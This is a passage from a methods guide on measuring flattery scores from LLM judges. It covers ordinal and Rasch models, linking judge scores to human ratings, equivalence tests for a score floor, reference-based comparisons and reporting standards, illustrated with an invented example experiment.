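An ordinal model doesn't assume that the points on a scale are evenly spaced. As in the model of Maia Polo and colleagues, each reply has a hidden level Z, and cut-points divide one score from the next. The probability of a score of k or lower is

P(score ≤ k) = σ(cₖ − Z)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The share of zeros is therefore σ(c₀ − Z), and its log-odds are c₀ − Z. If the cut-point stays the same, a rise in the log-odds of a zero equals the fall in the hidden level. This gives a rough estimate for the invented experiment:

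| Scorer and frame | Share of zeros, baseline to strong discouragement | Fall in average score | Fall in hidden level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text alone | 5% to 37% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Independent, text alone | 6% to 30% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Original, baseline in view | 100% to 100% | 0.0 | No estimate |
| Independent, baseline in view | 84% to 92% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The independent scorer's scores fell by only 0.1 points when it could see the baseline, but that corresponds to a fall of 0.8 units in the hidden level, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.4. Its scores apparently still reflected a little of the decline because fewer of the discouraged replies happened to be more flattering than their reference. The original scorer's scores were identical, so no model can recover a difference from them.

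A full ordinal model uses every score and not only the zeros. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed such a framework at the UK AI Security Institute. It estimates the effects of the scorer and of the model that wrote the text together:

Z = β₀ + β₁(scorer) + β₂(writer) + β₃(scorer, writer)

Here β₀ is the overall average, β₁ describes how leniently each scorer rates, β₂ describes how the models that wrote the texts differ, and β₃ describes how much particular scorers favour particular writers. The framework also estimates the cut-points, so a researcher can see whether the scores are evenly spaced. To test a floor, the researcher would replace the writer with the condition and add terms for the frame and for each combination of frame and condition. The combination terms measure the frame effect on the hidden scale.

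In the Bayesian framework, the researcher starts with a prior distribution for each quantity, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The scores then narrow these down to a range of probable values for each effect. The fitted model can also help explain disagreement between scorers. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was below zero. Simulated agreement was substantially higher after Dubois and colleagues removed each scorer's average tendency to rate high or low, so most of the disagreement came from differences in severity.

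All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without testing it on real scorers. Their priors are also poorly suited to data with a floor. The prior for the lowest cut-point is centred on −4 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a text with a hidden level of 0 gets the lowest score about 1.8% of the time. For 90% of the texts to get the lowest score, the hidden level would have to be about −6.2, but the priors for the overall average and the main effects are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A large data set would outweigh these priors, but a small one might not. A researcher studying a floor should choose priors that allow for many scores at the bottom.

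### Separating the texts from the scorers

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, separates the level of a text from the severity of the scorer and the difficulty of each step on the scale. For flattery scores it would be

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − τₖ

P(k) is the probability of the score k, θ is the reply's level of flattery, α is the scorer's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between the scores k − 1 and k. The higher α is, the more flattering a reply must be to get the same score. If θ = 1 and τ₁ = 0, a scorer with α = 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the reply a 1 as a 0, while a scorer with α = 2 is 2.7 times as likely to give it a 0 as a 1.

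Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the statistical model to hate speech. Nine language models answered a ten-item survey about each of 5,990 social-media comments, including whether the comment was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. The equation then has an extra term for each item's difficulty. The resulting scale ranked the comments much as a scale built from human answers did (a rank correlation of 0.916), but the most severe items were further apart. The language models needed a more extreme comment than people did before they agreed that it called for violence or genocide.

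The thresholds revealed a problem that agreement between the scorers did not. Each step up a scale should require more of the property than the one before. The thresholds for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no overall order, although agreement on violence was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). When two neighbouring thresholds are in the wrong order, the score between them is not the most probable one for any text. Merging neighbouring scores can repair such a scale, but merging 0 and 1 on a flattery scale would hide any decline from 1 to 0 and so raise the floor.

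*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a similar model to ratings of summaries and checked that human and LLM raters used all five scores. This check is especially important for a floor, because you can't estimate the threshold of a score that no rater gives.

With the Rasch model, as with the Bradley-Terry model, the data alone don't determine where zero lies, because adding the same constant to every reply's level and every scorer's severity changes no probability. Sachdeva and Boudol dealt with this in one analysis by fixing the comments' levels at their values from the human scale. Calibration texts can fix the zero point for flattery in the same way.

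The equation also gives each scorer a single severity and all scorers the same thresholds, so it would fit GPT-5.2 poorly in the study of attachment to chatbots, where that scorer rarely gave a 0. Users of Rasch models treat such a misfit as information about the scorer or the scale. For a suspected floor, they would check whether the Rasch model predicts lower scores for the least flattering replies than the scorer gives.

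### Linking model scores to human ratings

Bridge, the framework of Maia Polo and colleagues, connects a scorer's hidden scale with that of human raters:

Zₛ = β·Zₕ + γ·X

Zₕ is the level that people perceive, and Zₛ is the level behind the scorer's ratings. β measures how strongly the scorer responds to differences that people perceive, and γ measures the influence of other features X, such as length. The scorer and the human raters each have their own cut-points. A β near zero, or a lowest cut-point for the scorer that is too high, would suggest that the measurement made the floor.

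To fit the model, Bridge first calculates Zₛ from the scorer's probabilities for each possible score, which come either directly from the scoring model or from repeated runs. It then uses a set of human ratings to estimate the human cut-points, β and γ. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with six scorers and 20 to 320 human ratings. Even without features X, the corrected scores predicted other human ratings better than the scorers' raw probabilities did.

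With features included, all six scorers gave longer answers lower scores than the human ratings would predict, although earlier work had found that scorers favour length. Discouraged replies tend to be shorter, so an undetected length bias in a flattery scorer could distort the differences between conditions.

Bridge assumes that people and scorers respond to the same underlying quantity and that the scorer's deviations are linear. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the estimates can be misleading if the model is wrong or leaves out an important feature, and that γ describes an association, not a cause. A floor is not linear, so the correction may fail on the plateau if most of the human ratings are for openly flattering replies. The human sample should therefore include many replies from the plateau.

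### Why "no significant fall" doesn't establish a floor

A small study can miss a real fall in scores. Suppose the average falls by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval for the fall from −0.3 to 0.9. The fall isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 0.9 points.

An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a limit, here 0.5 points, or about one mild compliment in every two replies in the previous section's example. One test then checks whether the data rule out a fall of 0.5 or more, and another does the same for a rise. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

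Suppose the average falls by 0.10 points between two conditions, and the differences for individual messages have a standard deviation of 2.0:

| Messages | Standard error | 90% interval for the fall | Result with a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | −0.43 to 0.63 | Undetermined |
| 200 | 0.14 | −0.13 to 0.33 | Equivalent |

Neither study finds a significant fall, but only the larger one rules out a fall that would matter. To show only that the scores have stopped falling, the researcher could leave out the test for a rise.

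The limit needs a practical justification. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention of ±0.1 standard deviations, which is about ±0.18 in log-odds. If 37% of replies in a condition score 0, this convention would treat any share from 33% to 41% as practically the same. A researcher who used only the share of zeros would need more than 1,000 replies per condition to rule out larger changes.

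*LLM Judges as Raters* tested whether a new version of a scorer could become more severe or lenient while its agreement with human grades stayed within 0.02 of the old value, a limit set before collecting data. Such a change would have been hard to notice, but in four of five version changes the agreement changed as well.

An equivalence test shows only that the scores are equal. The zeros that the original scorer gave with the baseline in view would pass any such test, even though the texts differ. To support the claim that the floor is real, the plateau scores must be equivalent, and the same scorer must give clearly lower scores to calibration texts in the same frame.

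### A usable zero for comparisons

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 for the baseline, mild discouragement and strong discouragement fitted the win rates exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0, so the comparisons couldn't show whether any flattery was left. Comparing the replies with a text that contains no flattery would settle the matter:

| | Baseline | Mild discouragement | Strong discouragement |
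|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a text with no flattery, if strengths are 3, 2 and 1 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Win rate against a text with no flattery, if strengths are 2, 1 and 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The researcher sets the strength of the text with no flattery to 0, which fixes all the other strengths. A win rate of 50% for strong discouragement would then mean that the scorer rates those replies as no more flattering than the reference.

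Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, used a series of references to turn comparisons into scores. They asked a model for the worst and best possible summary of an article, then for a summary of intermediate quality, and then for one on either side of it. This gave five references, numbered 1 to 5. A scorer compared each new summary with every reference and gave probabilities for "better", "worse" and "similar". The score is

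s = Σ i · [P(better than i) − P(worse than i)]

A summary that beats references 1 and 2, matches 3 and loses to 4 and 5 scores 1 + 2 − 4 − 5 = −6. Scores can range from −15 to 15 and get their meaning from the references, so −6 indicates a summary about as good as reference 3, and 0 has no special meaning.

With Llama-3 8B as the scorer, the method's average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.37, compared with 0.34 for ordinary standalone scores and 0.36 for the best purely pairwise method. For dialogue, the pairwise method was slightly better, at 0.49 against 0.46. Adding references raised the correlation for summaries slightly, from 0.348 with two references to 0.374 with five and 0.378 with nine.

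These correlations only test whether the method ranks different summaries of one article correctly, not whether a given score means the same for every article, which a threshold requires. The references are also a model's attempts at each level, and nobody independently checked whether they reached it. Lawrence and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they note that writing new references for every article is expensive.

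For flattery, the lowest reference should therefore be a reply after an editor has removed all the flattery and a person has checked the result. It should be about as long as the replies under test, and the scorer should see each pair in both orders. With two references per message, comparing 200 replies from each of the three conditions would take 2,400 calls.

### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat the check needs the following information:

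- every reply, with its message, its condition and the baseline reply that served as its reference
- the full scoring prompt for each frame, including the scale, the rubric and the order in which the texts appeared
- the exact version of each scorer, its settings and the dates of the calls
- every individual score, and the share of replies at each score by scorer, frame and condition
- the calibration texts, how the editor made them and how each scorer rated them
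- the main contrast, the limit for equivalence and the rules for exclusions, with the date of each decision and any later changes
- the number of messages, the method of resampling and, for a statistical model, its cut-points, priors and fixed values
- the number of failed or unreadable ratings in each condition, and what the researcher did with them

*LLM Judges as Raters* is a good model for much of this. It published the raw output of all 110,571 calls, along with the prompts, the analysis code and a list of departures from the original plan. It also set a rule in advance for handling impossible scores. If a scorer gave 100 on a scale that allowed only steps of 40, the audit recorded 80 and also kept the original 100. The English essays came from a competition whose rules forbid redistribution, so the audit released the scores with the essays' official identifiers and a program that checks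 whether another researcher has the same source file.
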